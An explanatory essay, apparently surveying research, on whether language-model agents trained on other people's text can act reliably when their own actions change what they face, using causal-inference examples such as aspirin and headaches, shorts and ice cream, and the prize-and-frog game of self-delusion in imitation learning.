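# Can language models act reliably in a world that their own actions change? Causal and correlational learning from interaction

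## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on a huge fixed collection of documents, most of which people wrote for one another, and it learns what tends to follow what. Many companies now also run these models as agents, which pursue a goal by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. An agent may edit files, run programs, send messages or buy things. Researchers in causal inference, machine learning and AI safety disagree about how reliably a system that learned by predicting other people's text can act once its own actions change what it faces next.

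Suppose a company runs a web shop and has several thousand repair logs from its engineers. In these logs, the shop recovers nine times in ten after someone restarts the service. A model trained on the logs learns to predict recovery after a restart, which is the right prediction for new logs from the same engineers. Now the company lets the model type the commands. The engineers restarted the service only when a memory graph looked abnormal, but they didn't record that they had checked it. The model restarts the service without checking the graph, including in cases where the engineers never would have, so the nine-in-ten figure no longer holds. Sooner or later, one of these restarts interrupts a write and damages the database. The model then has to deal with a situation that hardly appears in the logs, because the engineers hardly ever damaged the database. The only difference between the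 two uses is that the model now chooses the commands instead of the engineers.

### From predicting text to choosing actions

Developers usually build an agent in stages. In *pretraining*, the model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model so that the token that came next becomes more probable. The model's predictions don't affect the documents. *Imitation learning* uses much the same procedure but narrows the data to records of an expert doing the job. The expert may be a person or a stronger model. Learning from a stronger model is called distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the model being trained as the student. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model typically attempts the task itself. A person or a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the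 actions that led to high rewards more likely.

Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal Confusion as an Argument Against the Scaling Hypothesis*, use "offline learning" for training on a fixed data set and "online learning" for training on data that arrive along the way, typically under the learner's influence. They consider online learning more powerful, but also potentially dangerous and often impractical. For example, a repair agent that learns on the live shop will at some point break it.

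The narrower term *on-policy* matters more for what follows. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions, and data are on-policy if the policy being trained picked the actions recorded in them. Otherwise they are off-policy. The survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), *Causal Machine Learning*, makes this distinction for logged episodes. It is different from the distinction between imitation and RL. Offline RL, for example, learns from a log of rewards that somebody else's actions earned, so its data are as second-hand as the engineers' logs. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite combination, imitation with on-policy data, in which the student writes its own attempt and the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token serve as the reward. Fu, Huang and colleagues find that recent public reports, including those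 on the Chinese models Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, share a move towards training on the model's own attempts. So "it has only ever predicted other people's text" is a fair description of a model in pretraining, but often not of a finished agent.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The usual explanation of why it matters who chose the actions in the data comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels: association (what does seeing X tell me about Y?), intervention (what happens to Y if I do X?) and counterfactual (would Y have been different if X had been different?). Information from a higher level can answer questions at a lower one, but not the other way round.

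Aspirin and headaches, one of his examples, are enough to show all three. The figures here are purely illustrative.

| | Mild headache | Severe headache |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all headaches | 50% | 50% |
| How often people take aspirin for it | 20% | 80% |
| Gone in two hours with aspirin | 90% | 40% |
| Gone in two hours without aspirin | 80% | 20% |

Aspirin helps in both columns. Now imagine a diary that contains thousands of headaches, whether the person took aspirin, and whether the pain went, but nothing about severity. Questions of association are ones the diary can answer, such as how often people take aspirin when they have a headache, which is the example in *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). Another is how often the pain went among those who took it. Four in five of the people who took aspirin had a severe headache, so

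P(gone | aspirin) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

while most of those who took nothing had a mild one, so

P(gone | no aspirin) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

As a prediction this is perfectly good. If a stranger takes an aspirin, bet on a longer headache. As advice it is backwards.

For advice one needs the level of intervention, which Pearl writes with a *do*. The expression do(aspirin) means that something outside the system sets whether the person takes aspirin, which cuts the link between taking it and whatever normally determines that, here the severity of the pain. Everyone takes it, mild and severe alike:

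P(gone | do(aspirin)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

P(gone | do(no aspirin)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

Severity is a *hidden common cause*, or confounder, which is an unobserved variable that influences both the action and the outcome. It makes the two correlate for reasons other than the effect of one on the other, and here it gives the correlation the opposite sign from the effect. A longer diary would only estimate the misleading 50% and 68% more precisely. Pearl writes that passive observation alone cannot yield such answers "regardless of how big the data".

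"Alone" matters in that sentence because, if the diary did include severity, one could compute the effect in each column and average the results, weighting each column by how common it is. The two *do* lines above do this, and Pearl gives the general formula as Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z). The calculation is correct only if Z is the one variable that influences both X and Y, and Pearl points out that in this set-up no amount of data can confirm that assumption. It has to come from a *causal model*, a description of which variables influence which. The alternative is to run an experiment. If a coin toss decides who takes aspirin, severity no longer affects who takes it. Pearl notes that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that planning systems learn them by trying out the actions they have.

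Answering a counterfactual question takes more information than predicting the effect of an intervention. One such question is whether someone whose severe headache went away after taking aspirin would have recovered without it. Suppose a trial on severe headaches found that 40% of people recovered with aspirin and 20% without. Aspirin may have caused half of the recoveries among those who took it. The same result is also consistent with a stranger case, in which aspirin caused all of those recoveries but prevented recovery in another 20% who would have recovered without it. No trial can distinguish these cases, because nobody can have the same headache both with and without aspirin. An agent choosing its next command mostly needs to predict the effects of interventions, and most of the dispute is about whether models can do that.

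### What an agent's actions change

"Acting changes the world that the model was trained on" can mean several things, and they call for different repairs.

It can mean that actions lead to situations absent from the data, as with the damaged database. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called *distribution shift*, and an agent can cause one through its own actions. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes this problem as compounding error: a student trained on a teacher's records learns in the situations the teacher encounters, so after an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it drifts further and further from anything it was trained on. Long jobs make this worse. An agent with an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in a hundred-step job, and everything after that mistake may be unfamiliar.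 This problem doesn't require a hidden cause. Even if the engineers had recorded every glance, the logs would still contain few damaged databases. On-policy data help directly because they include the situations that the learner's own mistakes create.

Acting can also break the link between an action and the expert's hidden reasons for it. The model may then fail at its first step, even in a situation it has met many times. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem in models trained on an expert's actions and observations. The expert knew some fact Θ (theta) and chose the action A accordingly, but the model chooses A without knowing Θ. The logs supply P(outcome | A), in which A carries information about Θ, as aspirin did about severity. The model needs P(outcome | do(A)), in which A carries no such information. If the model then treats its own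 choice as evidence about Θ, it makes a further error, which the paper calls self-delusion. When the model can observe Θ, the two quantities are equal and imitation is safe in this respect. The shop could therefore fix the problem by giving the agent the memory graph, but not by adding more logs of the old kind.

Finally, people and other systems may respond to the agent. Once the shop's staff find out that the agent restarts the service at the first complaint, they complain sooner, so a complaint no longer means what it did in the logs. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study the simplest version, where the system only makes predictions but others act on them. For example, when a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The distribution of cases is fixed in ordinary training, but in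 this setting it is D(θ), which depends on the parameters θ of the deployed model (Ortega uses θ differently).

The obvious remedy is to keep retraining on the new data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges if the loss function is well behaved and the world's response to a small change in the model is small enough; otherwise it may never converge. Even when it does, it may not reach the best model. In their example of a biased coin, μ is the strength of the real pattern and ε is the strength of the world's reaction to the prediction. Retraining converges on μ/(1 − ε), whereas the model with the lowest loss has μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are 0.22 and 0.25. The retrained model is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, but a different model would lead to data that are easier to predict. The analysis also assumes that the same model always provokes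 the same reaction, which will not be true of staff who are still working out how to get the agent's attention.

Training the repair agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the shop, produces on-policy data, so the agent learns what restarts do when it orders them. But the sandbox has no staff, so the data won't show staff starting to complain early.

### The argument, the reply and its limits

The debate takes its name from the argument that a model trained on records of what others did has learned correlations, and that these will be unreliable when the model acts. Pearl holds that any system that optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, stays at the level of association, however clever its objective. Kirk and Krueger apply the argument to pretrained language models, as a reason to doubt that more data and larger models will be enough.

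This is less certain for text than for headache diaries. Much of what people write is about causes, including reports of experiments, and a model that has learned from the report of a randomised trial has had access to the result of an intervention, even if someone else intervened. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes further and argues that training on text from very many contexts is a way of finding causal structure, because the model can learn which changes in a passage make a difference to what follows. He likens this to the experimental method. The comparison seems strained in one respect, since an experimenter decides what to vary, while the model takes whatever variation the text contains. But he gives a reason not to assume that a model trained on text is ignorant of causes, though his argument needs evidence about what such models do when they act.

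The reply is that a model trained on the results of its own actions does learn what causes what. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) makes the strong claim that an agent comes to understand causes by acting, getting feedback and connecting the two, and that a digital environment with consistent rules is enough for this. Kaddour and colleagues say that, in short, RL is already causal. Tests of reasoning provide some suggestive evidence. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), models answered causal-inference questions from which the experimenters had removed the instructions. Those trained by online RL averaged 89.6%, against 39.5% for imitation and 30.9% for offline RL. However, the models were answering questions about interventions, not carrying them out.

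An agent trained this way learns only about the actions it tried, in the environment where it tried them, and only as far as the reward reflected what mattered. Kaddour and colleagues observe that most modern RL research uses simulators that can generate unlimited data, whereas a hospital or a web shop cannot generate data so freely. A reader asked Kirk and Krueger why a confused model would not simply unlearn its confusion. They replied that continued training with the original prediction objective may just replace the old misleading correlations with new ones. They leave open whether online training in the environment where the model is used avoids this problem.

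### What would count as robust

Nobody should expect an agent that never errs, and a debate about whether agents are "reliable" goes nowhere without a standard. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, supply a usable one. Their measure is *regret*, the difference between the expected utility (the average score) of the best possible policy and that of the agent's policy. An agent is then robust over a stated set of changes Σ if, for every change σ in the set,

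E[U | best policy under σ] − E[U | agent's policy under σ] ≤ δ,

where δ is the loss one is willing to accept. Their own theorems cover only tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment, but the standard makes sense without that restriction.

Suppose the shop accepts a loss of five percentage points relative to the best possible policy. If that policy would fix 90% of faults after a software update, the agent has to fix at least 85%. If another update makes half of all faults impossible to fix from the command line and the best policy fixes only 45%, an agent that fixes 41% passes. The agent has to meet this standard after every update, so one that does well after nine updates but fails badly after the tenth is not robust over the ten, even if its average is good.

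The standard can't be applied until someone specifies Σ and δ, and whether the agent may learn after the change or must cope at once. Many disagreements about robustness are probably disagreements about Σ. One engineer at the shop may call the agent robust because it has kept working through every software update, while another may disagree because it performed poorly after the staff learned to complain early.

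## The argument from hidden common causes

Kirk and Krueger direct their argument at scaling, the idea that larger models, more computing power and more data can lead to generally competent AI even if the training objective stays simple. They think causal confusion (relying on a feature that goes along with the right answer without causing it) is likely to stop such models from reasoning with human concepts. They think it is somewhat less likely to stop the models from understanding those concepts, and even less likely to stop them from becoming highly competent.

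The argument has four premises:

1. Pretraining minimises prediction error on a fixed data set. Any correlation that reduces the error is worth learning, whether or not it is causal.
2. The data leave out some causes of what the model has to predict. A correlation that rests on a missing cause is unstable, because it changes whenever that cause becomes more or less common.
3. More data of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of the same correlation.
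4. Developers then use the model to make decisions, and the model's own actions bring about situations in which the correlation fails.

If all of this holds, a model can predict new documents extremely well and still choose badly, and there is no reason to expect scale to fix this. People disagree about how often text leaves out the causes that matter, and whether more text supplies them. Few dispute how pretraining works, or that developers use the trained models as agents.

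### Sun, shorts and ice cream

Kirk and Krueger give the example of somebody who wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun is out. They put the chance that the person buys ice cream at 90% if the person wears shorts when it's sunny and at 25% if the person wears shorts when it isn't. Clothes have no effect on appetite. The other figures here are illustrative.

| | Sunny | Not sunny |
|---|---|---|
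| Share of days | 50% | 50% |
| Wears shorts | 80% | 20% |
| Buys ice cream, whatever the clothes | 90% | 25% |

Suppose a model sees the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. Four in five of the days with shorts are sunny, against one in five of the days without, so the model learns

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77

P(ice cream | no shorts) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38.

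Both predictions are correct. Now an ice-cream seller asks the model how to sell more, and it recommends giving away shorts. Once the seller decides who wears them, shorts carry no information about the weather:

P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = P(ice cream | do(no shorts)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575.

The seller has paid for a lot of shorts and sold no extra ice cream.

The predictions themselves go wrong if the model is used in a town where only one day in ten is sunny. People there have the same habits, but dull days are so common that most days with shorts are without sun, and the chance of an ice cream on a day with shorts falls to about 0.45.

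| | Half the days sunny | One day in ten sunny | Both towns pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream on days with shorts | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Ice cream on days without shorts | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Ice cream if someone else decides about the shorts | 0.575 | 0.315 | 0.445 |

Pooling equal numbers of days from both towns gives 0.66, which is wrong for each town, and adding a million more days from each wouldn't correct it. So including data from the place where the model will work isn't enough. Kirk and Krueger say the training data would also need the same mix of weather as that place, or else labels showing where each record comes from.

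Labels do correct the predictions, because the model can then learn 0.77 for one town and 0.45 for the other. But a label is no substitute for observing the sun when the model has to make decisions, although Kirk and Krueger write as if it were. Within each town, ice cream is still more common on days with shorts, so a model given the label still recommends shorts in both places. Only a record of the weather itself, or an experiment, would show that the shorts make no difference.

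The post also miscalculates P(ice cream | shorts). It weights the 90% and the 25% by how common sunny days are, P(Z), but the correct weight is the share of sunny days among days with shorts, P(Z | X). If half the days are sunny, the post's formula gives 0.575, which is the probability under intervention. The conclusion still holds, since P(Z | X) also changes with the climate. But the formula makes the observed and interventional probabilities equal, and the argument is about the difference between them.

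The figure under intervention also changes between the towns, from 0.575 to 0.315. The causal effect of shorts stays the same, at zero everywhere. Kirk and Krueger accept that the causal model may predict purchases less well, but they recommend it for deciding what to do.

### Why observation alone can't choose between causal stories

The sun could explain the records, but wearing shorts might also make people want ice cream, or people who have bought ice cream might go home and change into shorts. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach the general point that if two variables are statistically dependent, either may cause the other, or something unobserved may cause both. With suitable probabilities, all three explanations produce exactly the same records, with shorts on half of all days and ice cream on 77% of the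 days with shorts and 38% of the days without, and their predictions differ only when someone intervenes.

| Story | Ice cream if someone imposes / forbids shorts | Shorts if someone imposes / forbids ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Sun causes both | 57.5% / 57.5% | 50% / 50% |
| Shorts cause ice cream | 77% / 38% | 50% / 50% |
| Ice cream causes shorts | 57.5% / 57.5% | 67% / 27% |

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns structural causal models, which use an equation to determine each variable from its causes and chance. For almost all such models, another model produces the same observations but gives different answers about interventions. Similarly, even complete knowledge of the effects of interventions almost always leaves some counterfactual questions open.

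"Almost all" here means that exceptions exist but their share of the total is zero, just as a dart has zero chance of hitting one particular point on a board. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, use different mathematics to reach a similar result, that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models. For the step from observing to intervening, which matters most to an agent, they find no exceptions: without assumptions, the observed distribution never determines all the effects of interventions. Exceptions do occur in the step from interventions to counterfactuals, for example in systems where nothing happens by chance.

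The theorem applies only to a learner that assumes nothing and has to answer every possible question about interventions. Assumptions can supply what the data lack, as they did for aspirin, and *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) treats them as a requirement of causal inference in general. Anyone who knows that people in this town dress in the morning and buy ice cream in the afternoon can rule out that buying ice cream causes them to wear shorts. Nobody can learn that order from a table of clothes and purchases, but it is common knowledge.

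*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows how much information can be missing in a worst case, which the theorem does not tell us. It describes a family of systems with n variables in which a description of constant length can be enough to answer every observational question, while the answers about interventions require on the order of n² bits. Ten times as many variables then means about a hundred times as much missing information, even with infinite observational data. The paper concludes that training a language model on observational prediction need not lead to competence with interventions in such worst cases. This leaves open how much the variables people write about resemble those cases.

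### Does the way models learn add a further limit?

The hierarchy theorem is about what the data contain, so it applies even to a perfect learner. Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that language models face another obstacle because of how they learn.

Their evidence comes from Corr2Cause, a test by Jin and colleagues. Each question lists in words which variables correlate and which are independent, and proposes a causal claim. The right answer is yes only if the claim holds in every causal graph that fits the list. Suppose a closed system has three variables, A and B both correlate with C, and A and B are independent of each other. Then C must be an effect of both, so the right answer to "A causes C" is yes. Now suppose instead that all three correlate, but A and C are independent given B. Then A may cause B and B cause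 C, or B may cause both A and C. The right answer to "A causes B" is no, because the claim holds in only some of these graphs.

GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29.1 on this test without training for it. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed positives and false positives. A LLaMA model with seven billion parameters reached 92.0 after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. However, Roy and Parbhoo also report that the performance of fine-tuned models collapses after just renaming the variables.

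Their obstruction theorem is meant to explain such failures. It covers systems that score an answer by weighting fixed features of the text. An examiner with a printed checklist is in a similar position if she can change how many points each item is worth but can't add items. When two answers look almost the same on the checklist, no moderate set of points will separate them. In symbols, the difference between the two scores is at most

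B κ √(2δ),

where B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how far apart the features of the two answers are, with 0 for features that point in the same direction. The proof multiplies the largest permitted weights by the distance between the features. Its last step works only if both sets of features have the same overall size, a condition that the theorem doesn't state.

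Bigger graphs have longer descriptions, but the part that decides the answer stays short. In Roy and Parbhoo's data, the average description grows from 112 tokens with seven variables to 1,149 with 24. They estimate that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d² for d variables. The largest possible difference in score then shrinks in proportion to 1/d, so going from six variables to 24 cuts it to a quarter.

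The bound isn't specific to causation, and would also apply to two long sums that differ in one digit. It holds only while the network's features stay fixed, which theorists call the lazy regime. Pretraining can't meaningfully be in this regime, because a new network starts with random features and ends with ones that represent grammar and meaning. Fine-tuning may come closer to it. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge in their appendices that a network can learn new features only by leaving the lazy regime, and that escaping the obstruction within the model would require this. The fine-tuned LLaMA model's score of 92.0 is also in tension with their claim that the failure is fundamental, at least for graphs of up to six variables.

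For larger graphs they built an extended test with seven to 24 variables. They compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a small model by current standards with 355 million parameters, with GLM-5.1 inside a procedure of their own. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Variables | RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | GLM-5.1 with their procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | 69.7 | 91.4 |
| 11–15 | 58.2 | 88.7 |
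| 16–20 | 45.8 | 84.2 |
| 21–24 | 35.1 | 79.8 |

The correct answer to every question in the extended test is no, so a program that always printed "no" would score 100%. The middle column therefore shows how often the fine-tuned model rejected a claim. The decline in that column looks like what the theorem predicts, but part of the decline may arise because the model learned to answer yes more often about large graphs. The share of positive answers in the whole data set rises from 16% at seven variables to 46% at eighteen and above.

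The procedure in the last column asks a language model, whose weights stay fixed, a series of small questions such as "does C change if someone sets A?". A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate graph. On the original test, this raised GLM-5.1's score from 34.2 to 93.2. Roy and Parbhoo attribute the gain to interventions, but the procedure never actually changes a variable. The variables are abstract letters, so the model has no information about them beyond the list of correlations it was given. The gain must come from reasoning in smaller steps, and perhaps from averaging over several answers.

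Their main illustration has a further problem. They write that a chain (A causes B, which causes C) and a fork (B causes both A and C) give identical lists but need opposite answers. Under the rules of Corr2Cause, however, one claim about one list has one correct answer. Observation can't separate a chain and a fork with the same independencies, so a model can't determine from the list alone whether setting A would change C. A wrong answer on Corr2Cause shows a failure to work out what the observations imply, not that the observations were insufficient, because the test counts "this doesn't follow" as correct whenever they are. The hierarchy theorem is therefore the more serious of the two obstacles for a pretrained language model.

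### Text that reports interventions

An obvious objection is that text, unlike a table of clothes and purchases, also reports interventions. Pretraining data include drug trials, recipes, bug reports, safety manuals and many accounts of things that went wrong. One reader of Kirk and Krueger's post argued that a model has to learn a lot about causes to predict such documents, from particular facts (the moon causes the tides) to the general rule that correlation is not causation. He added that he had learned most of his own science from books and had never run a randomised trial. The authors replied that models probably would learn to imitate human talk about causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning, but they doubted that the learning would be robust.

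Text contains people's reasons for what they did, as well as the results of experiments. The sentence "I restarted it because the memory graph looked abnormal" gives the cause missing from the web shop's logs, and a model that has read many such sentences can learn what restarts do when the graph is normal and when it isn't.

The hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because its levels depend on which variables are chosen. Predicting the next word of a trial report is association at the level of words, even though the words describe an intervention.

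Zečević and colleagues gave the best-known sceptical account of this in their 2023 paper on "causal parrots". As Roy and Parbhoo summarise it, language models sometimes appear to reason causally because their training text contains causal facts, and the models recite correlations among those facts without making an inference. The paper describes this with "meta" causal models, whose variables include statements about what causes what. The sceptics therefore accept that models can learn causal facts from text, and a model that has memorised the results of aspirin trials gives good advice about aspirin. The difficulty is with questions whose answers nobody has written down. Roy and Parbhoo cite a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that models could retrieve known causal relations but failed to infer new ones from statistical evidence. Those models were much weaker than today's,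 so the finding is probably more dated than the distinction between reciting and inferring.

Other readers of the post argued that models could infer hidden causes themselves. A network that reads about shorts, sunscreen and ice cream might infer that something lies behind all three, as Mendel inferred hereditary factors that he couldn't see. Defenders of the post replied that such a model can guess at hidden variables but can't confirm which guess is right, and that Mendel had needed to intervene by crossing his peas. Another reader argued that misleading correlations are shallow patterns, and that a model that compresses more and more text will drop them in favour of the true structure, which accounts for more of the text. That seems right where the text as a whole supports one explanation. But the three explanations for shorts and ice cream fit the records of the two equally well, and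 compression would at best pick the simplest. The compression argument therefore needs other documents that mention the weather, and there are plenty of those for shorts and ice cream.

Pietsch has the most detailed theory of how training could extract causes from text, and it depends on the same condition. In his example, rain always makes the street wet, and raincoats go along with a wet street 95% of the time. A model that relies on raincoats even slightly will make some errors that a model relying only on rain avoids, so training should eventually teach the model to ignore raincoats. But this works only if the text mentions the rain. If it doesn't, raincoats are the best predictor available, and training will strengthen the model's reliance on them.

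Pietsch calls the general requirement homogeneity, meaning that nothing else relevant may vary between the cases a learner compares. For a language model, this means that the preceding text must determine at least the probabilities of what comes next. He considers this plausible and justifies it by the success of language models. But he grants elsewhere that the text may leave out relevant circumstances, such as the speaker's psychology or the real-world setting, and he sees this as a reason for models to output probabilities.

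Probabilities can adequately account for missing circumstances that vary at random, since these only add noise, but not for those that vary together with something in the text, as sun does with shorts. Language models' success at prediction doesn't show which kind is missing, because a model that relies on shorts also predicts well. Pietsch therefore shows how a model could learn causes from text that mentions them, but doesn't answer Kirk and Krueger's point about text that omits them.

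Many reports of people's actions also don't provide the evidence that an intervention would. "I took an aspirin and the headache lasted all day" describes an action, but a million such posts would only reproduce the misleading correlation from the headache diary. Writers also select what to report. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) describes evaluations in which GPT models inferred causal links where there were none. One possible explanation Zhao and colleagues give is that text marks causes with words such as "therefore" and "lead to", while hardly anyone writes that two events were unrelated. For example, people don't report that putting on shorts left their desire for ice cream unchanged. The bias isn't universal, since Zhao and colleagues also cite work in which Qwen models often refused to infer a cause from text that contained enough evidence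 for one.

### Situations that nobody has described

An agent will eventually face a combination of circumstances that no document describes. In that case, whether reports of other people's interventions are enough depends on how the new situation relates to the ones in the reports.

Suppose a web shop has twenty on/off settings, and we want to predict how fast the site runs. There are 1,048,576 configurations, and people have written about only a handful. If the effects simply add up, 21 reports are enough to predict every configuration: one with all settings off and one for each setting switched on alone. If settings can also interact in pairs, it takes 211. If any group of settings can interact in its own way, a configuration's speed can't be predicted from reports about the others, however many there are. Much of engineering is closer to the additive case, because engineers design parts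 to work independently. Effects are less independent in medicine, where two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

So a model may be able to act well in a situation that its training text doesn't describe. Somebody who has read that a restart interrupts running writes, and that an interrupted write can damage a database, can predict that a restart may damage a kind of database that nobody has written about. To do the same, a model must have learned the two mechanisms in a form it can combine, not just which sentences usually follow which. The theorems don't settle whether training produces such knowledge. Experiments with models trained only on recorded behaviour or text provide more direct evidence.

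Even a model that combines mechanisms perfectly will lack local facts. Suppose this shop runs a job at 3:00 a.m. that copies the day's orders, but no manual mentions it and the only engineer who knew about it has retired. The model may know everything about interrupted writes and still restart the service at 3:05, because it doesn't know that a write is in progress. More pretraining text from elsewhere won't supply that fact.

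Text can still teach the model to investigate before it acts. Troubleshooting guides contain methods as well as results, such as listing the running jobs before a restart or trying a change on a copy first. Listing the running processes would be enough to find the three-in-the-morning job. Cooper and Velasquez take a roughly similar approach. They use a pretrained language model as a source of prior knowledge about how variables tend to affect one another, and have it propose which variable to set and to what value. A separate learner then learns how the system works from the results of these interventions, which are mostly carried out in simulated systems. They justify this by saying that the pretraining corpus is "largely about causal claims". That is surely an exaggeration, but the approach only needs enough such claims to suggest a sensible first experiment.

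## When a model takes its own actions as evidence

An agent works from a history that it has partly written itself. Twenty steps into a job, the repair agent's history includes twenty of its own commands and their results. In the logs it learned from, engineers had looked at something before issuing each command, so the command was a clue to what they had seen. The agent's own commands contain no such clue. If a model treats them as the same kind of evidence, it makes the error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. This can happen even if the model predicts the engineers' logs perfectly.

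### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. Let Θ be the box with the prize, and let a be the box that somebody opens.

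In the records, the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, so

P(prize | a) = 1.

This is correct for the expert's games. Now the model plays. It doesn't know where the prize is, and the expert opened each box half the time, so it picks one at random. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it becomes certain of a prize, whichever box it picked. But a random choice has nothing to do with Θ, whose probabilities should stay at one half each. For box 1 this gives

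P(prize | do(a)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the same gap for imitation with hidden variables in general.

In this simple game, the model finds out the truth as soon as it looks into the box. That changes if the evidence is noisy. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, and a player gets only a glimpse into the box, which is right 80% of the time. The model opens box 1 and glimpses a frog. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is

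P(Θ = 1 | a = 1, frog) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

The correct calculation leaves out the 0.9 and the 0.1, which describe how the expert chooses:

P(Θ = 1 | do(a = 1), frog) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20.

So even after glimpsing a frog in box 1, the model still rates the prize as more likely than not to be there. Its own choice had raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and the frog lowers it only to 0.69.

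More evidence does not necessarily help. Suppose the game continues with the prize in the same place, and the expert in the records chose afresh each round with the same 90% accuracy. Each time the model opens box 1 and glimpses a frog, it correctly divides the odds on box 1 by four, but it also multiplies them by nine because it treats its own choice as evidence. It gives box 1 a probability of 0.84 after the second frog and 0.92 after the third, when the correct values are 0.06 and 0.02.

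In this game, a wrong belief can sustain itself whenever the expert in the records is more reliable than the glimpses. If the expert were right only 70% of the time, the glimpses would eventually correct the belief. A better expert makes the delusion worse, because the model has learned to give more weight to choices like the ones it is now making. Swamy and Choudhury (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found sharp thresholds of this general kind in a toy problem. A model trained only on the expert's records eventually matched the expert on one side of the threshold but never did on the other. They call the typical failure "latching", in which the model repeats what it did before.

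Ortega and colleagues show the same thing with five slot machines. Their expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If a model counts its own choices as evidence, playing a machine and losing doubles the odds that that machine is the best rather than any given other one. The choice multiplies those odds by six, and the loss divides them by only three. In one run of twenty rounds, this model played machine 3 nineteen times, although it paid out only five times. In a second run it also settled on a wrong machine, and in a third it found the right one. When the model treated its past choices as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs. Six runs are weak evidence on their own, but the arithmetic explains their results.

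Every word a language model writes is an action. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that has to name who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who name an author usually know who it is, so the model goes on to write more about Maxwell, as if its guess were informed. A repair agent could likewise write "this looks like a memory leak" as a guess and treat it as a finding ten steps later. The strength of this effect in trained language models is an empirical question.

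### Treating actions as interventions

The remedy is to update only on the results of one's actions, and never on the fact that one chose them. In the notation of Ortega and colleagues, the agent should draw its next action from

P(next action | do(past actions), past observations).

An agent can do this by drawing a value of Θ from its current probabilities, acting as the expert would if that value were true, and then using the result to update the probabilities. Statisticians call this procedure *Thompson sampling* and use it to balance exploration against reward. After finding one frog in box 1, the agent has an 80% chance of supposing that the prize is in box 2, so it usually switches. It opens box 1 again only 26% of the time, compared with 65% for the deluded model. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges on the expert's.

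One difficulty is that the agent has to know the causal structure. If a host waited until someone opened a box and then put the prize in that box, the records would look exactly like those of the infallible expert. But opening box 1 would then make it certain that the prize is there, so P(prize | do(a)) would be 1. The agent can't work out which game it is playing from any number of records. Also, a model trained to predict the next word has no separate entry for Θ that anyone could update by hand.

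Ortega and colleagues therefore build the correction into training. An expert who knows Θ watches the model play. Before each move, the model assigns a probability to each box and draws its choice from these probabilities. The expert then names the box she would have opened. Training penalises the model for having given that box a low probability, but the game continues from the box that the model opened. This is *counterfactual teaching*, because nobody carries out the expert's move. The model also predicts the contents of each box it opens and learns from the actual contents, which is *factual teaching*.

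The games in which the model opened box 1 and glimpsed a frog show why this works. The model's choice was a guess, so the prize is in box 1 in only 20% of these games, and the expert names box 1 in 26% of them. The model learns to predict 26%, the same figure as Thompson sampling, without anyone writing down a causal model. In the expert's own records, by contrast, she opened box 1 again 65% of the time after the same start, because her first choice had usually been right.

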